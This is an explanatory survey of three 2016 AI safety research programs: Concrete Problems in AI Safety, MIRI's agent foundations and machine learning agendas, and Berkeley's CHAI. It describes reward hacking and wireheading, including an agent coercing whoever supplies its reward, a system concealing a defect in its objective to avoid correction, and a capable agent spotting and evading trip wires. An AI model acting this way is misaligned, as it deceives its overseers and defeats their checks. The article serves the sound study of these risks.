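# Three 2016 research programs for the safety of machine learning systems

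## Background: AI safety research at the start of 2016

AI safety research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do not cause people unintended harm. Between May and August 2016, three groups set out research programs on the safety of machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written entirely by people. Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of five accident risks to study in existing systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked mainly on the mathematical theory of advanced AI, announced eight theoretical problems about advanced machine learning. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI),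 whose early work concerned machines that are uncertain about what people want.

MIRI announced that half its team would spend most of their time on the new problems for at least a year. It cut the work back within about a year, and the reasons are still in dispute.

### Objectives, rewards and what goes wrong

In supervised learning, a programmer gives the system examples together with the right answers, such as photographs labeled according to whether they show a cat. The system adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels, as measured by an objective function, a formula that scores performance. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) used the cat example to explain why anyone would want a machine to learn its goals too. Nobody can plausibly write out the rule for recognizing a cat, but people can write a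 program that learns one from examples. A known weakness of the method is that the system may go wrong on inputs unlike its examples, because the examples determine what it learns.

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It learns from these rewards, without a list of right answers, and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, so the agent maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. Systems that learned to play Atari games in the mid-2010s worked this way, with the game score as the reward.

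A utility function is an older idea, from economics and decision theory. It assigns a number U(o) to every possible outcome o, and an ideal agent picks the action a that maximizes the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. Reward, by contrast, reaches the agent through some channel, such as a camera or a score counter, and an agent that is good enough at maximizing reward may do so by taking control of the channel. A utility function can refer to the world itself, but Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that nobody knew how to write even a simple one, such as a function that measures the amount of diamond in the agent's surroundings. The programmer defines diamond in terms of atoms, while the agent's own model of physics may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom.

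A person has to specify what counts as success for a machine learning system, and the system then optimizes what the person specified. Amodei, Olah and colleagues observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so more training does not fix the problem and may make it worse. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), imagined a learner rewarded for its score in a video game. If it finds a glitch that produces enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that its programmers cared about, and a more capable learner is more likely to find the glitch. Soares and Fallenstein cited a comparable case in hardware, a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, tasked with building an oscillator,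 used the tracks of a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified the signals of nearby computers.

When the task is a game, the harm is a wasted training run. Taylor and colleagues also considered a much more capable system that makes plans for curing Parkinson's disease. One plan rents computing power and searches through possible remedies. Another fills the landscape with robotic laboratories and damages the biosphere. If the objective includes only the cure, it gives the system no reason to prefer the first plan.

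A system clever enough to understand what its designers meant would not necessarily pursue it. Soares and Fallenstein drew an analogy with humans, who understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but use contraception anyway. The designers also could not count on repairing the objective later, since a system that models its programmers would have reason to conceal a defect in its objective if a repair would stop it from achieving that objective. Both arguments concern systems far more capable than any that existed in 2016, and safety researchers disagreed about how much weight to give them.

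### MIRI's 2014 agenda

MIRI (2015) wrote that the basic difficulty of its mission was the lack of smarter-than-human machines to work with. With its 2014 research agenda, which it renamed the agent foundations agenda in 2016, it tried to find work that did not need such machines. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein posed three challenges: to design an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, to specify goals worth pursuing, and to make the agent cooperate with programmers who correct their mistakes. Most of the technical problems fell under the first challenge, and three of its topics illustrate the agenda as a whole.

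Decision theory is the study of which action is best. This is difficult to determine for a computer program that always gives the same output on the same input, because comparing actions means working out what would happen if the program did something that it will not in fact do. Soares and Fallenstein considered a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. The program and its copy must make the same move, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Under standard causal reasoning, however, the program should defect, because that reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the program's own.

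Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. The agenda's example is a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine, where a ball enters through one chute and may come out of either of two others. Ordinary probability theory can describe uncertainty about which machine is in the box. It cannot describe the uncertainty of a reasoner who knows exactly which machine it is but still cannot work out where the ball will come out, because the theory assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Any real program has limited computing time and so faces this kind of uncertainty, especially when it reasons about other programs.

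The third topic, which the agenda calls Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is how an agent can trust a more capable successor. The agent cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a formal proof of the obvious argument, that the successor's reasoning is sound because it resembles the agent's own sound reasoning. According to the theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on formal proof cannot certify another agent that reasons in the same system. Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in toy models, but no general one.

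MIRI used an analogy with chess to explain why it began with problems so far from any working system. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the full tree of moves and countermoves. No computer could run it, but without the idea of a game tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. MIRI hoped to develop an equivalent idea for general intelligence. The agenda's stated goal for superintelligent systems was that "theoretical understanding comes first".

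The agenda also had shorter sections on accepting correction, having a low impact on the world, and noticing when training data leave a question open. MIRI's machine learning agenda later included versions of all three, and two have close counterparts in *Concrete Problems*. Up to 2016, however, these topics were secondary in MIRI's research. The funder Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's best results from 2015 and 2016 and noted that all five belonged to agent foundations.

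### The people and the money

The field was small, and researchers contributed to one another's programs rather than forming three rival schools. Paul Christiano, the clearest example, had written a technical report for MIRI on logical uncertainty in 2014. When MIRI announced its machine learning agenda in May 2016, it thanked him and its own senior researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for seeding many of the initial ideas. It also thanked Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for valuable discussion. The next month, Christiano and these three were among the six co-authors of *Concrete Problems*. That paper acknowledged Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's new agenda, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley researcher whose work on cooperation between humans and robots it discussed as one approach to side effects.

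Many of these people spoke that summer at a colloquium that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran at MIRI's offices. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). According to the schedule in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, Russell gave the opening talk, Christiano spoke on how to train an aligned reinforcement learner, Taylor presented MIRI's new agenda the day after Christiano's talk, and Hadfield-Menell explained how to design a machine that lets people switch it off. Bart Selman of Cornell and Michael Wellman of Michigan, who both joined CHAI as investigators, also spoke. Later that year, Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell helped organize a workshop on reliable machine learning at the NIPS conference. CSER, a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, co-sponsored the workshop.

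CHAI and MIRI also shared a funder. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. A few days after the launch, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, which made the grant despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. In the same post, MIRI mentioned that Olah, Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that the funder had stated an interest in supporting work related to *Concrete Problems*. Steinhardt and Amodei had already taken part in a discussion of MIRI's strategy in October 2013.

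The similarity between the programs' problem lists is only weak evidence that the problems are the right ones, because the researchers had been in contact and the lists did not arise independently. The differences between the programs are more informative, since several of the researchers had heard each other's arguments and still chose to work in different ways.

There had also been public statements of what the field should do before the three programs. A 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI had drawn thousands of signatures, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave many examples of worthwhile research. Amodei and colleagues remarked that this paper covered several other topics and treated accidents more briefly than theirs did.

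### May to August 2016

- May 4: MIRI announced the machine learning agenda. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team, were to spend the bulk of their time on it.
- May 27 to June 17: the colloquium took place at MIRI's offices.
- June 22: Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced *Concrete Problems* on Google's research blog. He described most earlier discussion of AI risk as "very hypothetical and speculative".
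- July 15: MIRI gave notice of the new title for its 2014 agenda, which it had first published as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The change was meant to help readers tell the two MIRI agendas apart.
- July 27: MIRI released the full paper by Taylor and colleagues.
- August 29: UC Berkeley launched CHAI.

The last date is well established. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2016) gives August 29 on its news page. Carmichael reported in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse* that the announcement came on a Monday, and August 29 was a Monday. Two days later, Conn (2016) congratulated Russell on the launch in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

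### Two senses of "theory-first"

MIRI may have put theory first because it believed that nobody could reach safety any other way, or because of who worked there, what proved tractable, and what the institute could fund or chose to prioritize. The machine learning agenda is a useful test of these explanations, because for a time MIRI committed half its researchers to something that looks like the opposite of its usual work.

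How opposite it was depends on which of two meanings "theory-first" has. The phrase can describe a choice of subject, which is to study idealized agents before machine learning systems. The puzzle of the box and the ball is theory-first in this sense because it concerns any reasoner with limited time to compute and involves no learning system of 2014. MIRI explained this order in *New paper* (2016), the post that accompanied the July release, by saying that the least understood long-term problems probably need the most work and are the most likely to change how researchers see everything else.

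The phrase can also describe a choice of method, proof before experiment, and in that sense it fits even the machine learning agenda. Taylor and colleagues studied learning systems, but they wanted guarantees that after a certain period a system "makes zero significant mistakes". No finite series of trials can establish that. It requires a theorem and assumptions under which the theorem holds. Amodei and colleagues, who worked on some of the same problems, proposed experiments for each of theirs.

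In May 2016, half of MIRI's team switched to a different subject but used largely the same method. If MIRI later returned to agent foundations, that is evidence about which subject it preferred, but little evidence about whether it ever seriously considered an experimental approach.

In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein defended their method on safety grounds, arguing that when mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing is not enough without a formal understanding of why the system should work. Their reasons for choosing the subject were partly practical. They gave the most space to reliable agent design because it offered the most questions that someone could work on at the time, and they left out program verification, which they thought crucial, mainly because many others were already studying it.

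## Concrete Problems: five accident risks to study in existing systems

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that results from the poor design of an AI system. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, privacy, fairness and economic effects, which they listed as separate subjects. They argued that researchers could study accidents in the systems of 2016, and that the results would probably help against both short-term and long-term risks. They also thought people could discuss accidents usefully without assuming superintelligent agents with the wrong goals, which public discussion of AI accidents had mostly concerned.

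*Concrete Problems* gives three reasons to expect accidents to matter more over time. Reinforcement learning was becoming more useful, and its agents change the environment they learn from. Agents and environments were also growing more complex, which makes side effects and reward exploitation more likely. Finally, systems were gaining autonomy. A speech recognizer that produces a transcript can do limited harm, while a controller in a factory can do damage before anyone can correct it.

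The authors sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong:

- The designer writes down the wrong objective. Side effects and reward hacking arise in this way.
- The designer knows the right objective, or can find out by asking a person, but cannot afford to check it often. The system then has to extrapolate from a few checks. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right, but the system has not learned enough, or has learned from poor data, and acts badly as a result. Safe exploration and distributional shift belong here.

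In an interview published in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei explained the last kind of failure by comparing the system to a child who has never touched a stove. The child may be learning in the right way and still get burned. The running example in "Concrete Problems" is a fictional robot that cleans an office.

### Side effects

Suppose the robot has to move a box across a room and receives reward for that alone. If a vase stands on the shortest route, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives no value to anything except the box. The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every possible side effect. Amodei and colleagues thought a general solution was worth looking for because side effects are similar across very different tasks (painting and cleaning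 robots, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture). They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of a room often reflects what people want.

Their most direct proposal was an impact measure, a penalty for changing the environment more than the task requires. In its simplest form, the robot maximizes

R − λ · d(s, b)

where R is the reward for the task, s is the state that the robot brings about, b is a baseline state for comparison, d is the distance between the two states, and λ is a weight that sets how much the distance matters.

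The hard part is choosing the baseline b and the distance d. "Concrete Problems" discusses several baselines without giving figures, but an example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Three yes-or-no facts describe the room: whether the box is across the room, whether the vase is broken, and whether there is a mug on the desk. The distance between two states is the number of facts on which they differ, and λ is 2. At the start, all three are no. While the robot works, a colleague puts a mug on the desk. The robot can go straight through the vase (task reward 10), go around it (9, because this takes longer), or go around it and then take the mug away (8).

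| Baseline state | Straight through | Around the vase | Around, then remove mug | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 9 | 8 | Straight through |
| The room at the start | 4 | 5 | 6 | Remove mug |
| The room if the robot had stood still | 6 | 7 | 4 | Around |
| The room if the robot had let go of a box held above the vase | 8 | 5 | 2 | Straight through |
| The room after a slow route known to be safe | 8 | 9 | 6 | Around |

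If the baseline is the starting state, the straight route changes all three facts and scores 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. The robot scores highest by avoiding the vase and removing the mug, so that only the box has changed. It therefore undoes something a person did on purpose. Amodei and colleagues called this baseline "very naive" because an agent using it will resist every change in its surroundings, including natural changes and people's actions.

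A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had stood still. The mug would have been on the desk anyway, so removing it counts as a change under this baseline, and the robot goes around the vase and leaves the mug alone. However, stopping can cause harm. If the robot is holding a heavy box above the vase, and "doing nothing" means switching off its motors, the box falls. The baseline then contains a broken vase, so the robot receives a penalty for keeping the vase whole.

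Third, Concrete Problems suggests starting from a policy that is known to be safe but performs poorly, such as a very slow route, and improving on it. In the example, this gives the right answer and no longer penalizes the robot for moving the box, but it requires the designer to have a safe policy already.

The result also depends on the weight λ. If the baseline is the room with the robot standing still, a λ below 1 makes breaking the vase worthwhile again, and a λ above 9 makes it best for the robot to do nothing. How the designer describes the room matters as well. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the representation and the distance measure.

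Instead of defining the penalty by hand, a designer could have a system learn it from many tasks and then apply it to new ones. "Concrete Problems" also suggested penalizing influence, so that the robot would avoid situations in which it could easily do damage, for example by not bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure called empowerment describes how much information an agent's possible actions carry about the future state of its environment, but it would not work unchanged because it does not track the size of the agent's impact. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. If somebody merely writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum. An agent that minimized empowerment might even destroy a vase to lose the option of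 breaking it later.

The remaining proposals in "Concrete Problems" addressed what people want more directly, since a side effect that everyone likes needs no penalty. A robot could work with a human toward the human's goals, which is the idea behind CHAI's early research. Or it could remain uncertain about its reward function and assume that random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

As a first experiment, "Concrete Problems" suggested a toy environment where an agent has to move a block among many vases without being told to avoid them. The obstacles would change in every episode, or attempt at the task, so that the agent could not memorize a safe path. If the penalty worked there, researchers could try it in real environments and then on new tasks. MIRI's machine learning agenda made its own proposals for impact measures.

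### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. If a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it can make new ones. A robot that hacks its reward may not do the intended task at all, unlike one that breaks a vase while moving a box.

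Concrete Problems argues that several general causes make design mistakes like these likely, and that researchers could study those causes. One is that the robot cannot observe the whole office, so its reward has to depend on an imperfect view. In theory, some function of the robot's observations and actions is always equivalent to the true objective, but it is often too complicated to use. Another cause is complexity. As with software bugs, an exploit is more likely to exist when the agent is more complex and has more strategies available. The designer may also need a neural network to judge whether the robot has achieved an abstract goal, and certain unusual inputs can fool such networks.

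Some measures stop being reliable when they become targets, which economists call Goodhart's law. In an ordinary office, the amount of cleaning done may be proportional to the amount of bleach used, but a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Feedback can also distort a measure. When an advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type, more people click on them, so an advertisement that is briefly popular can stay dominant permanently.

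The last cause Concrete Problems lists is that an agent may take control of the channel that delivers its reward, which researchers often call wireheading. If a person supplies the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Concrete Problems describes wireheading as particularly difficult to prevent.

In the simple systems of 2016, reward hacking usually did little harm. A company could find a broken feedback loop in its advertising system during testing or, failing that, replace the system and lose some revenue. Amodei and colleagues were more concerned about agents that act over long periods, because an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to give it up.

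"Concrete Problems" listed ten partial remedies for reward hacking and named a weakness in most of them. Capping the reward removes the incentive to seek enormous scores but does nothing about a robot that closes its eyes. Several different reward functions are harder to exploit than one, unless the same bad behavior satisfies all of them. The designer could freeze the reward function before the agent starts to act, but then the function cannot improve later. A more ambitious proposal was to make the reward function an agent itself, which would search for situations that the first system rates highly and a human rates poorly. This second agent would have to be more powerful than the first in some sense. The paper also suggested giving reward for the future states that an agent plans to reach. A designer could then penalize a plan to replace the reward function before the agent carries it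 out, when a penalty can still have an effect.

The proposed experiment used a "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its perceptions so that it appears to receive a high reward. Researchers could attach one to any reinforcement learning environment. *Concrete Problems* suggests it would be more valuable to build environments in which such a device arises naturally, such as a physics simulation where the agent can alter the light around it. A successful agent would still pursue the external goal in many different environments.

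### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when fully checking its behavior takes too much time or effort. For example, the robot should throw away a candy wrapper it finds in the office but keep a cellphone. It could avoid nearly every mistake by asking each person in the building about each object, but the constant questions would make it impractical. A designer might want the robot to maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do such an inspection for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as visible dirt, which track the real objective imperfectly. Limited oversight therefore makes the previous two problems worse, since these signals can miss a broken vase or a hidden mess that a careful inspection might reveal.

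The framework that Amodei and colleagues developed most fully is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. It works like ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent sees its reward only some of the time. In one version, training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task many times, say in 1,000 episodes, and records what it observes and does.
2. It learns its true reward for only a small share of them, say 100. These may be random episodes, or the agent may request the ones that would teach it the most.
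3. From those 100 episodes, it learns to predict the reward from what it observed.
4. It uses this predictor to estimate the reward in the other 900 episodes, and gives less weight to estimates that are uncertain.
5. It improves its policy with both the true and the estimated rewards, and then repeats the process.
6. The researchers judge the agent by its true reward in all episodes, including the ones where it never saw that reward.

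An agent could also ignore the 900 episodes without visible rewards and learn only from the other 100, but it would usually learn very slowly. The 900 episodes still contain information about how the environment responds to actions, which the agent can use to plan. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and reliably as if all 1,000 rewards had been visible.

The office robot might begin with a few detailed evaluations by a person. It could then learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts those evaluations well, and later that visible dirt is a useful signal that is easier to check. It would also have to learn when each signal fails. Sweeping dirt under a rug makes the user look satisfied but does not improve the detailed evaluation, so a robot that optimizes the detailed evaluation has a reason to avoid doing it. "Concrete Problems" expresses the hope that such a robot would have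 an incentive to communicate openly, because it would benefit from as much easily obtained, accurate feedback as possible. The argument depends on the rare evaluations being reliable, because if the inspector never looks under the rug, the robot has no reason to avoid sweeping dirt there.

Two other approaches are distant supervision and hierarchical reinforcement learning. In distant supervision, people provide general facts or rough rules about many decisions at once. For language, they might specify that a sentence contains at least one noun on average. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it rewards for completing their parts. The top-level agent can then learn from infrequent rewards while its sub-agents receive frequent ones. "Concrete Problems" noted that the sub-agents might fail to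 serve the top-level agent's real goals, much as an AI system might fail to serve a human's.

Concrete Problems suggests starting with very simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes, and then moving to Atari games. There, an agent might request the reward for a few informative frames, such as one where an enemy ship explodes, and learn the rest from the score on the screen. Researchers could then make the task harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one, which would also test for reward hacking.

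### Safe exploration

A learning agent sometimes has to try actions that do not look best, or it may never discover better ones. Common methods for doing this ignore danger. Some occasionally choose an action at random, and others treat untried actions as promising until results show otherwise. In a video game, a bad action loses a few points. The office robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. More sophisticated exploration can be worse than random exploration, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that makes a single random mistake.

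Engineers often deal with this by programming specific precautions, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when there are only a few dangers and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all the ways an agent might fail while running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. But they thought a little prior knowledge should often be enough to avoid the worst choices. Their example was a person who wants to learn about tigers and must choose between buying a tiger and buying a book about them.

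Researchers had already studied safe exploration more than the other four problems, so "Concrete Problems" mainly summarizes earlier work and suggests how to extend it to newer systems. One family of methods changes what the agent optimizes, for example by having it consider the worst case as well as the average. Such an agent will reject a mopping strategy that usually saves a minute but occasionally causes a short circuit, even though the strategy's average result may be good. An agent can also explore less, by starting from an expert's demonstrations, or do most of its exploring in a simulator.

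Other methods limit where the agent may explore. A small drone can try risky maneuvers high above the ground, where someone still has time to rescue it. An agent with a trusted policy and a model of its environment can check whether that policy could recover from an action before taking it. The drone, for example, would dive only if the policy could still pull it out. Asking a person to approve each risky action raises the oversight problem again, because there may be too many actions to check or too little time.

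Autonomous helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already provided some tests, but an agent could learn the particular dangers of one test without learning to be careful in general. "Concrete Problems" therefore proposed a varied set of toy environments containing physical and abstract hazards that a capable agent could predict from their patterns. The eventual goal was a single system that learned to avoid catastrophe in all of them.

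### Distributional shift

Distributional shift is the difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. A robot trained to clean factory floors may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office or, on first encountering an office pet, try to wash it with soap. After such a shift, a system may make more mistakes but remain just as confident. Some of the authors had seen this in speech recognizers trained on clean recordings and then given noisy ones. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei also cited a Google photo application that had labeled Black people as gorillas. He attributed the error partly to training data that was largely pictures of white people, and he said the system should have recognized that the input was unfamiliar.

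In the paper's notation, a system learns from data drawn from a distribution p₀ but is used on data from a different distribution p*, usually with few or no correct answers available for p*. The goal is for the system to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

One established approach assumes that the frequency of different inputs changes but the relation between an input x and the right answer y stays the same. A designer can then give each training example the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), the frequency of x in use divided by its frequency in training. Suppose that noisy recordings make up 1% of a training set of 10,000 but 50% of the recordings in use. Each noisy recording receives a weight of 50, so 100 recordings carry half the total weight, and the result depends heavily on which 100 were collected. If the training set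 contains no noisy recordings, weighting cannot help. Amodei and colleagues also objected that nobody can test the assumption without the right answers for the new data, so a system that depends on it may fail without warning.

*Concrete Problems* favored models that assume less. In a simple linear model, y equals a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. Assuming only that the noise averages zero for every input is enough to identify the correct weights, which remain the best ones when the inputs change. Econometricians had developed many methods of this kind, but few people had applied them to modern machine learning, and *Concrete Problems* left open whether they would work in complicated situations. A related method tries to estimate only how often a model is wrong on new data. It could be useful even when accurate predictions are impossible, because the correct output would then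 be a high estimated error.

Training a system on many different distributions might also help, as it had for one of the paper's authors in speech recognition. A system that detects unfamiliar data must then respond to it. It can ask a person, though there may not be time, or it may be unclear what to ask. A robot can also collect better information, for instance by moving closer to someone whose speech it cannot make out. Concrete Problems described this as largely unexplored.

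"Concrete Problems" suggested training a speech system on a standard data set and then testing it on noisy and accented speech. The system would not have to transcribe this speech well, but its confidence should be well calibrated, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It should also not get worse at the original task.

### Why the authors wanted a concrete agenda

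Amodei and colleagues wrote that a focus on extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and they cited critics who had complained about this. Olah made a similar point in Google's announcement and conceded that the five problems were minor at the time and would matter mainly for future systems. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman acknowledged that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. The proposed experiments addressed that doubt, since most needed only standard environments and methods.

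Amodei told his interviewer that he wanted the paper to fall between two bodies of work he had found before writing it. Machine learning researchers had studied parts of the problem, but their papers were scattered, often old, and tied to particular applications. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had considered machines smarter than humans. Amodei found their work thought-provoking, but he thought researchers should for now keep to the kinds of systems that people were actually building.

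His main argument was for the value of what he called the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, finds that the system has only part of it, and tries again. Researchers can't correct themselves this way when they study a machine that nobody can build yet.

The paper also had a social purpose, and by Amodei's account it succeeded quickly. He said the press and AI researchers, including Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of concern about long-term AI risk, had responded better than he expected. Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had objected mainly because earlier warnings were vague, and that the paper gave researchers something they could work on. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, whose technical advisers included four of the paper's authors, recommended it as a guide to the research his organization most wanted to fund. MIRI called it a "very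 promising" agenda in its newsletter. These reactions are good evidence that the paper made safety research more acceptable, but they came within weeks or months, before anyone could know whether the proposed methods worked.

### Whether the work would carry over to more capable systems

A researcher who chooses problems because they appear in present systems may miss problems that appear only in much more capable ones. Taylor and colleagues praised *Concrete Problems* as valuable and did not direct this objection at it, but the objection follows from their standard that solutions should still work for systems far more capable than any in existence. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system does not know some discoverable fact or cannot think of a certain strategy.

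Some of the remedies for reward hacking do not meet that standard. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a system so that it could not understand how its reward is produced, which works only as long as the system does not find out. They also suggested trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone and that alert the operators if a system exploits them. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it, and do harm in a less obvious way. A successful test on a weak agent could therefore give false reassurance about a stronger one.

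Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, also disagreed with MIRI about how much theory safety requires. In a public question session that October, hosted by MIRI (2016), its executive director Nate Soares said that he and Christiano differed on how hard it would be to align AI systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. Soares said they both saw this as a central reason why they worked on different projects. If Soares was right, experiments on systems that nobody understands could improve their behavior without giving reason to trust a more powerful successor.

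Amodei answered the general objection in his interview. He accepted that extreme scenarios might eventually arise and was glad someone was thinking about them, but he saw them as largely the same problems, especially side effects and reward hacking, in a much more powerful system. He therefore expected work on present systems to shed light on them. He called his disagreement with researchers focused on long-term risk "more tactical". MIRI described the difference similarly, as a choice to start with the long-term problems most applicable to present systems because they are the easiest to connect to existing research.

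Distributional shift supports Amodei's answer fairly well. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 MIRI talk, Taylor pointed out that a classifier with superhuman accuracy on one set of images might still not generalize as a human would, and so might be unreliable in a new environment. Greater capability does not remove this problem, and researchers could already study it in ordinary classifiers. Amodei's answer is weaker for a system that conceals a defect in its objective. No agent in the experiments proposed in 2016 could model its programmers well enough to conceal one, so researchers could not yet begin the cycle of testing and correction that Amodei valued on that problem.

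## MIRI's agenda: eight theoretical problems about advanced machine learning

In its 2014 agenda, MIRI took no position on whether advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of its day. MIRI based its 2016 agenda on a narrower question, stated in its May announcement: what if methods similar in character to current machine learning lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people's reasoning across many domains? MIRI thought the question worth answering because recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple neural networks could be powerful and general.

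Jessica Taylor, who led the work, described its assumptions in a 2016 talk that MIRI published. She assumed that future systems would look like stronger versions of existing ones, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that building AGI for particular tasks would be a good idea. She was not confident that all three were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She also gave weaker reasons for the same work: people who expected AGI to look quite different could still study machine learning because it was easier to investigate and unlikely to become irrelevant, and those who expected AGI much later could still work on the early scenario because it was more urgent.

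Taylor reasoned about systems that did not yet exist by imagining the systems of the time scoring higher and higher on their training tasks and asking what would go wrong.

### Tasks and autonomy

A task-directed AI carries out limited tasks that people give it. Taylor's examples were building a million houses and curing cancer. Nick Bostrom calls the opposite a "sovereign AI", which tries to improve the world on a large scale over the long term. People would help a task-directed system by clarifying the task and checking its plans, but the system would do most of the intellectual work. Taylor hoped such systems would be enough to prevent global catastrophes. Researchers could then design more ambitious systems under less time pressure.

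MIRI divided its eight problems by how much the system decides for itself. Three concern act-based agents, which base their behavior on what their users want in the short term. Such an agent gives up some capability or independence for safety. It may stop to ask a question, copy what a person would do, or help an overseer judge its actions. The other five concern systems that pursue goals in the world on their own, for cases where close supervision is not feasible. MIRI hoped to combine the solutions and also saw the variety of problems as a hedge in case some proved unsolvable.

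### Inductive ambiguity identification

Taylor and colleagues introduced this problem with an old parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that researchers became suspicious. They found that all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognize brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues a similar story about his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in their microscope slides.

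The problem is to build a classifier that detects when its training data leave an answer open, and consults a person only then. If the data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, for example, the classifier would detect the gap and request help. Taylor and colleagues regarded this as the same technical challenge as distributional shift in "Concrete Problems", but they wanted stronger guarantees than existing methods gave. Bayesian classifiers track their uncertainty, but they can represent uncertainty about something like the light level only if they have a variable for it. Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which is not good enough if a single error could be disastrous.

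The closest existing approach was "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined as follows:

1. The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, each of which gives an answer y for every input x. One of them is true, but the learner does not know which.
2. An input arrives, possibly one that an adversary has chosen.
3. The learner either gives an answer or outputs ⊥, which means "I don't know".
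4. If it gives an answer that is wrong by more than a small amount ε, the whole run is a failure.
5. If it outputs ⊥, it observes the right answer, or a noisy version of it, and continues.

The learner must keep the probability of a failed run below a chosen limit δ, and it must also limit how often it outputs ⊥. Without the second limit, a learner could succeed by never answering.

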